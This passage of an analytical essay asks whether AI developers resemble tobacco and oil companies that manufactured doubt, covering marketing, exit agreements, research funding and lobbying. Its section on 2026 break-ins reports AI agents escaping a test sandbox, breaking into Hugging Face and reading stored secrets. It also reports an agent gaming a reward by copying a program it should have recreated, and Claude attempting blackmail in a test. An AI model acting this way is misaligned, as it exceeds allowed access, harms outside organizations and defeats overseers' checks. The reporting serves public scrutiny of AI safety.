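Alexander raises the obvious objection to his own argument, that oil does harm continuously while AI becomes dangerous only at some later point. Half a degree of warming is bad and a full degree is worse, but GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, hurt nobody. A company could therefore build harmless chatbots now and worry about the dangers later.

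He replies that chatbots can do damage without hurting any of their users, because they "burn timeline", bringing forward the dangerous models that come after them. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently expected superintelligence in about 2043, which gave researchers twenty years to learn how to control it. OpenAI's advances then sped up the whole field, and the forecast moved to 2031, leaving researchers eight years.

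The numbers illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it. Alexander himself suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. They might also have moved their dates because the problem turned out to be easier than they had thought, which would have been true whatever OpenAI did. Eight years with advanced models to study could also be more useful than twenty years without them.

OpenAI's own defence was that gradual releases give society and researchers time to adapt. Alexander answered that a company which believed this would wait for people to adapt to one model before releasing the next, and OpenAI wasn't waiting. He then guessed at three better arguments that its staff might have in mind:

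- *The race argument.* A responsible company with a two-year lead should keep it for later and slow down just before the dangerous models arrive, when safety research is most useful.
- *The compute argument.* Finding the efficient methods early leaves computing power as the bottleneck. Computing power grows slowly and conspicuously, so the last stretch would be slower and easier to watch.
- *The fire alarm argument.* An early model that does something frightening but limited could provoke a serious response while there is still time.

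He was sceptical of all three arguments. OpenAI's competitors had caught up within months, so it had no lasting lead to use. Most of the safety researchers he had spoken to were already fully occupied with existing models. The arguments also require companies to start behaving exceptionally well just when the stakes and possible profits are highest.

What Exxon knew also concerned the future, which weakens the contrast between present and future harm. Most of the warming its scientists projected in 1977 had yet to happen, and few people would excuse Exxon's statements for that reason. The more important difference is that anyone could later check Exxon's projections against measured temperatures, while nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance that AI causes extinction.

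Some of the harm from AI is also no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers. The break-in was far smaller than the feared catastrophe, but it was the kind of event the fire alarm argument is about, and it led to renewed calls for curbs on the technology.

Alexander in effect set himself a reminder to check a year later whether OpenAI's promises had "ever gone anywhere". By late 2026 the record was mixed. OpenAI had called in 2023 for independent audits before new releases. Outside groups have tested its models since, but Altman did not promise independent evaluators "employee-like access" until September 2026, after Amodei had proposed it (Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, quotes his reply). In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and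 would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Alexander feared, that a commitment about a future danger would weaken as the danger approached.

OpenAI did stop some of its work after the July break-in and delay a new model called Astra, but the delay was short. Agence France-Presse reported that the company began releasing Astra on 3 September.

### Danger as a selling point

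Kayser-Bril thinks that talk of extinction is itself the industry's strategy, and cites a change in official language as evidence. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. But in September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Some months later, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

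The sequence fits his theory, but ChatGPT came out between the 2021 documents and the 2023 speech, and officials who had just used it had their own reasons to reconsider what AI might do. Kayser-Bril's other evidence is more awkward for the companies. At a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. So two AI developers, or their sister businesses, still answer some accusations of harm by questioning the evidence, as the cigarette makers did, though this does not show whether the experts believed what they said.

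Alexander quotes the writer Brian Chau's explanation of how a company could profit from calling its own product deadly. If OpenAI announced that it was exciting and innovative, people would recognize the self-promotion and ignore it, but if it warned that its products might take over the world, it would sound self-critical while telling everyone how powerful they were.

Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) applies this to customers and to the investors who have kept the companies going before they turned a profit. Altman warned energy utilities about AI attacks on the electricity grid while pitching OpenAI's products to them. Common Dreams reports that in August 2026 dozens of technology companies signed an open letter asking governments to pay for cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to "capable defensive AI". Some of the signatories sell such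 systems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes a related complaint in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She thinks Anthropic has focused on distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as everyday chatbot errors, and has used a "veneer of safety" in its marketing.

These examples show that danger can help sell AI, but several facts don't fit the idea that companies invented the danger for that purpose. OpenAI's founders expressed the fear in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were university professors when they signed the extinction statement. Meta's executives didn't sign it, though Meta had as much to gain from impressing investors as its rivals did. Warnings of danger also don't appeal to every investor. City AM's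 *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treats the warnings as a burden on Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

Apart from what she says about research funding, Guest bases her charge that AI companies *knowingly* mislead people mainly on the record of other industries. She argues that companies have lied many times to sell products and asks why AI companies should be different. This is a good reason to suspect AI companies and demand access to their files, but it doesn't prove that any particular company has knowingly misled people. Judge Kessler ruled against the tobacco companies based on their own memos, not on the record of other industries.

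Her charge also doesn't necessarily mean that AI companies are hiding dangers. A company that lies to sell AI may well exaggerate what its models can do, and if so, it is probably exaggerating their danger too. That would be dishonest, but tobacco companies lied by understating the danger of their products.

### Telling candour from marketing

A warning is evidence of honesty only if an honest company is more likely to give it than a company seeking attention. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that nine in ten honest companies would sign a statement about extinction, and six in ten publicity-seeking companies would too. A signature would then raise the odds that a company is honest by a factor of only 1.5. The example illustrates why the 2023 statement settles so little. Better evidence would have to require a sacrifice from the company or let outsiders check.

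Developers' private statements would be the most useful evidence of whether they hide dangers they know of. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* also quotes his claim that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear privately. Another NDTV report noted that he left before his equity had vested, so he had little financial reason to promote Anthropic.

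Coxon's testimony counts against the marketing theory, since a company using fear as advertising would sound more frightened in public than in private. The testimony also gives the doubt-merchant accusation some support, because executives who soften what they believe are partly obscuring the danger. But the softening can't be very effective if their colleagues describe the danger bluntly in public. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Salon mistakenly places at OpenAI, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

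Amodei told an interviewer that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He also said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high" and that he no longer liked to state it as one number, because it depends on which path the industry takes. A suspicious listener could take this as the careful phrasing Coxon described, but it is also a reasonable view of a risk that people can still change.

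Access for outsiders would be a better test than interviews. Amodei has proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, and he said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. It plans to give them desks, badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). How useful this is will depend on whether the evaluators can publish findings that Anthropic would rather they didn't. One reason for caution is a Financial Times report, cited by City AM, that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did not get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

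### What departing staff could say

Employees are the people most likely to reveal a hidden danger, and for some years OpenAI made that difficult. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements also prohibited any mention of their existence.

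Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, including some with Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI said it was removing the clause from its exit paperwork and releasing most former employees from it.

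In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had substantial information about the risks of their systems but only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, tolerate open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. California later put part of this into law. An act signed in September 2025 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

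The exit agreements are the closest OpenAI has come to the tobacco industry's secrecy. They suppressed criticism whether or not it concerned danger, and no one has yet shown that they kept a particular hazard from the public. They failed fairly quickly. By September 2026, Coxon was criticizing his former employers under his own name, and so was Joe Benton, who said he had left Anthropic "to hold AI companies accountable". Some insiders still prefer to stay anonymous. RealClearPolitics' *Trust Me, Big Tech Has Stopped Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026) links to an anonymous Guardian article whose writer says the industry is sidelining safeguards in favour of profit.

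### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI developers had safety problems of their own to report. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could find and exploit security flaws. It had removed their usual safeguards and placed them in a "sandbox", an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

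The dates show how long the developers waited. The OpenAI dates come from its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and two news accounts, Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) and Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

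| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models reach the internet without permission | By 26 May | Late May | 26 August |
| A security tool flags agents moving through OpenAI's network | 27 June | 27 June, but staff let the test continue | 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach |
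| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | Unclear | 30 July |

OpenAI took about a day to admit responsibility for the break-in once it knew, but three months to reveal that staff had seen models escaping in May. Exxon's papers took 38 years to reach the public, so even OpenAI's slower disclosure was quick compared with the precedents. The delay still mattered, because Anthropic's faulty tests dated back to April, and other companies might have checked their own sandboxes sooner if OpenAI had described its problem in early June.

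The earlier silence looks more like poor judgement than concealment. An employee who lets a test continue has underestimated a danger, and Sabin quotes OpenAI's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". To prove that OpenAI manufactured doubt, a critic would have to show that between late May and July it gave an assurance about its test environments that its staff knew was false.

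OpenAI's first public account made the break-in sound smaller than it was. The company said its models had become "hyperfocused" on a benchmark called ExploitGym and had gone looking for the answers. Hugging Face then reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, as Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. The agents had set up a base in a coding environment belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and changed their approach whenever one failed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, which is different from stealing the answers.

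Companies often get the first account of a breach wrong because they write it before the investigation ends. OpenAI's August account was much less flattering than its first. The company disclosed that the agents had gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server and had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. It also conceded that training may have encouraged such behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw, copied the original and received a reward for success.

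These are remarkable things for a company to publish about itself, but it is unclear how much of the disclosure was voluntary. Hugging Face had already released its own findings. Several state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's sent a subpoena two days before the report came out. If OpenAI expected investigators to read its files, it had little to gain by hiding what was in them.

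Anthropic's disclosure is harder to judge. It came nine days after OpenAI's admission and concerned tests going back more than three months. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package made by one of Anthropic's models ran on 15 outside systems. If staff discovered this in April, Anthropic withheld it for months. If they discovered it in late July, perhaps because OpenAI's trouble prompted them to look, they reported it promptly but had failed to notice it for months. Only the date of discovery would show which happened, so any rule on reporting incidents ought to require developers to disclose it. Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

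### What the courts have brought out

Most of the evidence against the tobacco companies came from litigation. During discovery, a stage before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and those filed in court may become public. Years later, researchers were still making new findings from tobacco documents obtained this way. Guest quotes Annamaria Baba and colleagues, who used them to study how the industry pressed for laws on access to scientific data and on data quality. That effort followed a "sound science" publicity campaign in which Philip Morris tried to create controversy over evidence that environmental toxins cause disease.

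The best-known documents from a case against an AI developer come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found. They include emails that became public in 2024. In one from May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote of the need to avoid a dictatorship based on AGI. The emails show plenty of rivalry, but the fears in them match what these men said publicly, whereas Wakeham's memo was damning because it didn't match what Philip Morris was saying.

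Testifying in the same case, Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had sent board members a memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The accusation concerned how Altman dealt with colleagues, not what he told the public about AI's dangers. If the accusation is true, it would still be a reason to give less weight to assurances from Altman that nobody can check.

Consumer lawsuits may produce more evidence about hidden harm. The parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while ChatGPT went on talking to him. If proven, that would amount to internal knowledge of a specific danger to a specific user. Stan notes that courts have refused to extend to chatbots the protection of Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs who get past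 that defence are more likely to reach discovery. Settlements like Character.AI's make evidence less likely to emerge, because they usually end a case before a trial makes internal documents public.

No memo like Wakeham's has surfaced from an AI developer. This isn't strong evidence that developers are hiding nothing, because none had surfaced from the tobacco companies by 1957, four years after the Plaza Hotel meeting. The absence is somewhat better evidence now than it was then, because AI researchers change employers and publish often, and denounce their former companies to large audiences.

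### Knowledge and denial

Developers do know of some serious dangers. Anthropic watched Claude attempt blackmail in a test, and OpenAI's staff saw models escape from a sandbox in May 2026. The first premise of the doubt-merchant accusation holds for hazards like these, but it is too strong for extinction. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a sincere judgement by a well-placed person, but it isn't knowledge of the kind Exxon had, and other informed people think the figure is far too high.

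The second premise, that developers deny the dangers, is false for extinction risk at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have publicly acknowledged it since 2023. Meta's executives did not sign the statement warning of extinction, but that is not the same as denying the danger. The premise is unproven for nearer-term dangers. OpenAI withheld information by restricting what its former staff could say until 2024 and by keeping quiet for three months about the escapes. Neither case has yet been linked to a public assurance that the company knew to be false, though a single document could establish such a link.

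Alexander's charge does not depend on the second premise, that developers hide dangers they know of, because he accuses them of continuing to build something they call dangerous. Their public statements about the danger are the main evidence for his charge, but they also weaken the comparison with tobacco companies.

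## Whether AI developers use research funding and calls for evidence to delay regulation

The two remaining premises of the doubt-merchant accusation are that developers' denials delay regulation and that the delay does harm. A company can cast doubt without denying anything itself. Cigarette makers called for more evidence before anyone acted and funded research that kept open the question of whether smoking was harmful, and critics say AI developers use both tactics.

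By 2018, before ChatGPT existed, people were asking whether AI companies might use doubt about superintelligence to delay regulation, as cigarette makers had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. There was little sign of this then, but the subject seemed suited to the tactic because many of the best-qualified experts work for the companies that would be regulated.

### Who pays the researchers

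In Wiblin and Harris's *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (2022), a podcast interview, Tegmark described tobacco as a case of regulatory capture. Governments are supposed to be strong enough to align companies' incentives with the public interest, but the tobacco and oil companies became rich enough to influence their regulators. He thought technology companies had started to do the same.

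His account of the history is too gloomy. He said that twenty years after the first medical article on smoking and lung cancer, the idea was "largely silenced and marginalized". By then the Surgeon General's committee had endorsed it and Congress had required warnings on cigarette packets. The tobacco companies may well have slowed the response, but by less than he implied.

For evidence about AI, he relied on *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla 2021), which he called one of the most depressing papers he had read in years. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no tobacco ties who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. The Abdallas ask readers to imagine a health conference where tobacco companies fund the event and many of the speakers, then point out that large technology companies sponsor NeurIPS, the leading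 machine-learning conference. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of its ethics workshops had an organizer with current or recent ties to such a company. The exception was a workshop on finance, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

For their main evidence, they listed all 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched their websites and CVs for money from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. In the table, "direct funding" means a grant or award to the professor, and "any tie" also includes graduate funding and past employment.

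| Professors | Direct funding, where sources are known | Direct funding, as a share of everyone | Any tie, where sources are known | Any tie, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics, 2015–2020 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

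The most striking figure, 97%, is also the least informative, because it leaves out 16 professors whose CVs lacked enough detail and counts a single internship as a tie. Mohamed Abdalla, who discloses that he interned at Google, would also count as having a tie. The share of ethics researchers who received direct company funding is between 39%, if none of the 16 did, and 71%, if all of them did.

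The ethics researchers received direct funding at the same rate as AI researchers in general, 58%. So the figures are no evidence that companies were singling out potential critics. The companies were paying for AI research, and some AI researchers also write about ethics.

The figures also do not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Other researchers had found that symposia on second-hand smoke sponsored by tobacco companies were skewed and of poorer quality than others. Somebody could compare funded and unfunded AI papers in the same way, but Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties and did not compare findings. They do have some evidence of steering at one company, Google. According to leaked documents, Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers, and a former employee in its policy department described deliberately using a professor to influence policy.

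Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies set out to influence academia, because the tobacco industry's motives became clear only through lawsuits. They think that money distorts research whatever the companies intend, since people who need grants will propose work that the funder is likely to approve. This is plausible, but it would make the companies a source of bias rather than deliberate promoters of doubt. The tobacco lawyers refused to fund any proposal that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, and nobody has found a similar veto over AI grants.

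The Abdallas also admit that the four universities they studied are all elite, that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to attribute a death to smoking than to show that an algorithm is damaging democracy. They say they kept the tobacco comparison despite its flaws because colleagues who read early drafts insisted that peer review would protect them from influence, and mentioning tobacco provoked a "negative gut reaction" that made readers more willing to consider the problem. They have good reason to doubt that peer review is enough, since medical research is peer reviewed too and medical researchers still worry about industry money. But a comparison chosen partly for the disgust it arouses shouldn't persuade anyone that the two industries behave alike.

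The study is also difficult to use in an argument about catastrophe, because the ethics papers it covers are largely about fairness and the social effects of algorithms. If company money softened this literature, it softened criticism of harms that exist today, as Kayser-Bril would expect. Jacobin nevertheless used the tobacco comparison in an article about extinction, and predicted that lobbyists would "wield academic research from corporate-linked experts" to protect the industry's profits.

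### Asking for more evidence

Companies can also delay regulation by insisting that governments wait for more research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used against rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, companies promoted biased science and told the media that there was not yet enough evidence to act. Casper and his co-authors fear that calls for "evidence-based AI policy" will also delay regulation, even when the people who make them mean well.

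They give several reasons why waiting for evidence is not neutral. One is that developers choose what to reveal. Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, and when the chatbot sometimes threatened users, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Another is that some harms are much easier to measure than others. A test can catch a model that insults an ethnic group, but a model that passes may still make subtler associations. A good safety record can also mislead when the feared event is rare, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

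Their solution depends on distinguishing *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use, from *process regulation*, which sets procedures developers must follow, such as registering large models, reporting incidents or letting outsiders assess the risks. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and found in February 2025 that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

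This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it is more useful than the tobacco comparison that accompanies it. Casper and his colleagues take the costs to companies a little too lightly. They call the risk of burdening the wrong company with paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true of registration but is less obviously true of independent risk assessments. Still, people who cite thin evidence to oppose disclosure as well as bans are opposing the means of improving that evidence.

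The comparison rests partly on a test in which Casper and colleagues print three statements with the subject blacked out and invite readers to guess which comes from the AI debate. In one, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wants no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from a 2024 letter about a California AI bill, the congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress complain about "hypothetical risks" and worry about American competitiveness. The third is from a 1990 paper on climate change by the physicist Fred Singer, who considers the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action".

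Whether a demand for evidence is reasonable depends on how much evidence already exists, and blacking out the subjects of these similar-sounding statements hides that. The doctor was speaking a year after the Surgeon General's report. The same words would have been reasonable if he had been asking for evidence that a newly invented drug was harmful. Casper and colleagues themselves write that limited scientific understanding can be "a legitimate (but not necessarily decisive) argument" for postponing substantive rules, a sentence that would sound like the other three if its subject were removed too.

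Casper and his co-authors quote S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign before turning against it. Green wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". He knew his own industry well, but innocent people also ask for proof when accused. Similar wording is only a reason to look into a speaker's motives. Casper and his co-authors also warn readers against jumping to conclusions from quotations taken out of context.

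### The people accused of delaying

It is more revealing to ask whether people who demand evidence say what would satisfy them and support efforts to collect it. The cigarette makers never named a result that would settle whether smoking was harmful, and they withheld their own chemists' findings.

Casper and colleagues direct their most specific charge at a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. The article called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. It did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its authors. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations,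 without naming those affiliations.

That was a real lapse, and the note did little to correct it. A legislator reading about the need for caution should know that one of the authors is a Meta executive. But a conflict of interest does not show that someone is insincere, as Fisher's case illustrates. These five also hardly hid their affiliations, and only Pineau worked for a company that builds frontier AI.

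The 2024 article did not make clear what would satisfy its authors. It set four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues found these too vague to use and pointed out that a database of AI risks already existed. Anyone who wanted to delay regulation could say that a taxonomy needed more work.

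The proposals Bommasani and his co-authors made the next year count in their favour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, rejects the idea that policymakers should wait for observed harms. It accepts modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing as evidence. It recommends that developers publish information about their systems, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and that someone collect reports of harm after a model's release. Li was one of the report's three leaders.

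A month later, all five authors with undisclosed affiliations co-wrote an article in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues' *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2025). The article explains how policymakers can "grow the evidence base now", according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. By this point the two sides wanted much the same thing, and they had never been very far apart personally. Casper and his co-authors thank Bommasani for discussions, and both men helped write the International AI Safety Report. People running a tobacco-style campaign would have had no reason to ask for laws that force companies to open their files.

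The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), arguing that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from AGI are "not meaningful" because there are no past cases with which to calibrate them. They conclude that policymakers should avoid committing themselves on the basis of such estimates. The objection has some force against anyone who multiplies a guessed probability by the value of humanity's future. But it also rules out confident claims that the risk is tiny, since those depend on the same kind of estimate. Narayanan reviewed a draft of the California report and signed the *Science* article, so he too supports collecting evidence.

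Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, comes closest to the tobacco pattern. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argues that governments should make new rules only after they understand the *marginal risk* of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Marginal risk is worth knowing, because banning a chatbot achieves little if it tells a would-be poisoner nothing that a search engine would not. But outsiders cannot measure the marginal risk of a model that they cannot examine. Unless Casado also supports rules that would give them access, his condition could delay regulation indefinitely. Readers can see from his affiliation that his firm would profit from the delay, but nobody has produced evidence that he doesn't believe his own argument.

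### What experts agree on

The tobacco companies called for more evidence to dispute a finding that scientists had settled by 1964, whereas experts have not settled whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues write in the California report that powerful AI could do severe and possibly irreversible harm and that experts disagree about how likely this is. Experts also disagree about whether AGI is possible, when it might arrive and how to recognize it.

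AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, according to the largest survey on the question, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. These are guesses, and the survey is three years old and predates most of what AI agents can now do.

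The split over AI risk is very hard to blame on the developers. The tobacco industry had to find and promote sceptics, and its own executives backed their doubts. In AI, several chief executives are among those raising the alarm. The sceptics include academics with no obvious stake, and many AI researchers distrusted grand predictions long before the current companies existed, because earlier rounds of hype had ended in funding cuts. Meta is a partial exception among the big developers. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025, publicly ridiculed the idea that AI would wipe out humanity. Meta benefited from this, but nobody has shown that he privately thought otherwise.

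The cigarette makers' campaign was dishonest even though it began ten years before the official consensus on smoking. A company could exploit real disagreement about AI in the same way, so that disagreement does not by itself show that developers are acting in good faith.

The disagreement is also mostly about catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported AI agents escaping a test environment and attacking real computers, so nobody can reasonably doubt any longer that this can happen. Lofgren and her colleagues wrote in their 2024 letter that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help create dangerous weapons. That was a fair description of the research at the time, and nothing on that scale has happened since. But a company that still dismissed every cyber risk as hypothetical in late 2026 would contradict published findings, including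 its competitors'.

### What the companies lobbied for

The California bill that prompted the letter, SB 1047, applied to developers of the most expensive models. It would have required them to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and undergo outside audits, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill.

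Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill singled out models by their size and ignored how people would use them. He then commissioned the report by Li, Bommasani and their colleagues. Its recommendations helped shape SB 53, a narrower bill that Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed a year after the veto. SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety practices but does not require audits.

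The demand for evidence led to a report and then a law within twelve months, whereas the cigarette makers' research committee operated for decades without producing anything similar. However, the law was weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed and did not require the audits that some people wanted.

According to San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*, the companies meanwhile lobbied "aggressively" in 2025 for federal protection from state and local rules. President Trump responded with an AI Action Plan that threatened to withhold money from states whose rules he thought hindered innovation. Congress considered the ten-year ban on state regulation that Amodei attacked in his opinion piece, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

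San Francisco Public Press also writes that the experts Newsom commissioned found companies "resisting transparency and oversight in dangerous ways". In their own, milder summary, the experts (Bommasani and colleagues) write that the industry "has not yet coalesced around norms for transparency" and describe "systemic opacity in key areas". A company can be opaque because it resists oversight or because nobody has required it to be transparent.

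AI companies were divided in the same way in their political spending before the 2026 elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a group of political committees that campaigns against strict state AI laws and began with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The AI industry was therefore funding both sides of the debate, whereas the tobacco companies had been much more united.

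### The charge of hypocrisy

In August 2026, Public Citizen criticised an open letter on cyber defence signed by technology companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. The companies warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks. Common Dreams reports that Branch replied that a threat serious enough to demand urgent government action "is serious enough to demand binding rules". He also wanted independent oversight of the companies that had created the threat.

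Branch is right that a company contradicts itself if it tells the government in August that the danger is urgent and tells a legislature in September that it is speculative. But opposing a particular rule because it would help China, or because rules would differ from state to state, doesn't contradict the letter. The letter's wording does give Branch some support. It says that attacks will spread as "models around the world" improve, which makes the danger sound outside the signatories' control, though several of them were building the models.

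Critics also need to say which companies they are accusing. Anthropic signed the letter, but it had come to favor SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 and opposed the federal ban on state rules. Critics can still object that it continues to build the models, as Alexander does, but that is a different complaint. OpenAI fits Branch's description better because it had fought SB 1047. Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It may have changed its mind after the Hugging Face break-in, or it may want to replace strict state laws with a lenient federal one. OpenAI could remove that suspicion by supporting state laws until Congress acts.

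Political incentives are another reason to be cautious about companies' sudden conversions on regulation. Common Dreams cites a Wall Street Journal report that technology companies that had given heavily to Trump were hurrying to donate to Democrats before the midterm elections because they feared that a Democratic majority would subpoena their records. Companies that change their donations to suit the likely winner may do the same with their views on regulation. Any subpoenas could also produce the internal documents that the doubt-merchant accusation has so far lacked.

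### Delay and its harm

On the third premise, delay has certainly happened. California's legislature passed a bill on frontier AI, Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the state enacted a weaker law a year later. Lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Meta probably contributed, though Newsom had reasons of his own and might have vetoed the bill anyway. This delay is easier to date than anything the tobacco industry's doubt campaign achieved.

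Several AI developers have delayed regulation, but mainly by talking about competition with China, conflicting state laws and engineers leaving California, rather than by casting doubt on the danger. The argument that there is too little evidence to regulate came most prominently from members of Congress, investors and academics. Nobody has shown that developers paid for that argument as cigarette makers paid for theirs, so the claim that they delayed regulation by manufacturing doubt is unproven. The claim that Anthropic delayed regulation by any means is mostly false, at least for the California laws and the federal ban.

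The premise that the delay did harm is even weaker. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, so the year of delay cannot explain those incidents. SB 1047's audits might have caught the faulty test environments, but only if an auditor had looked at the right tests at the right time. To establish harm, a critic would need to identify an injury that a particular delayed rule would have prevented, then weigh it against the rule's downsides.

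Epidemiologists can in principle estimate how many lives an earlier cigarette rule would have saved, because smoking killed people every year and the rule would have persuaded some smokers to quit. Frontier AI has no comparable annual toll from which to estimate the harm of a year's delay in regulation. The delay will have done very little harm if that year's models were safe, and a great deal if it allowed a dangerous system to arrive before anyone could control it.

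## Why reactor construction stalled

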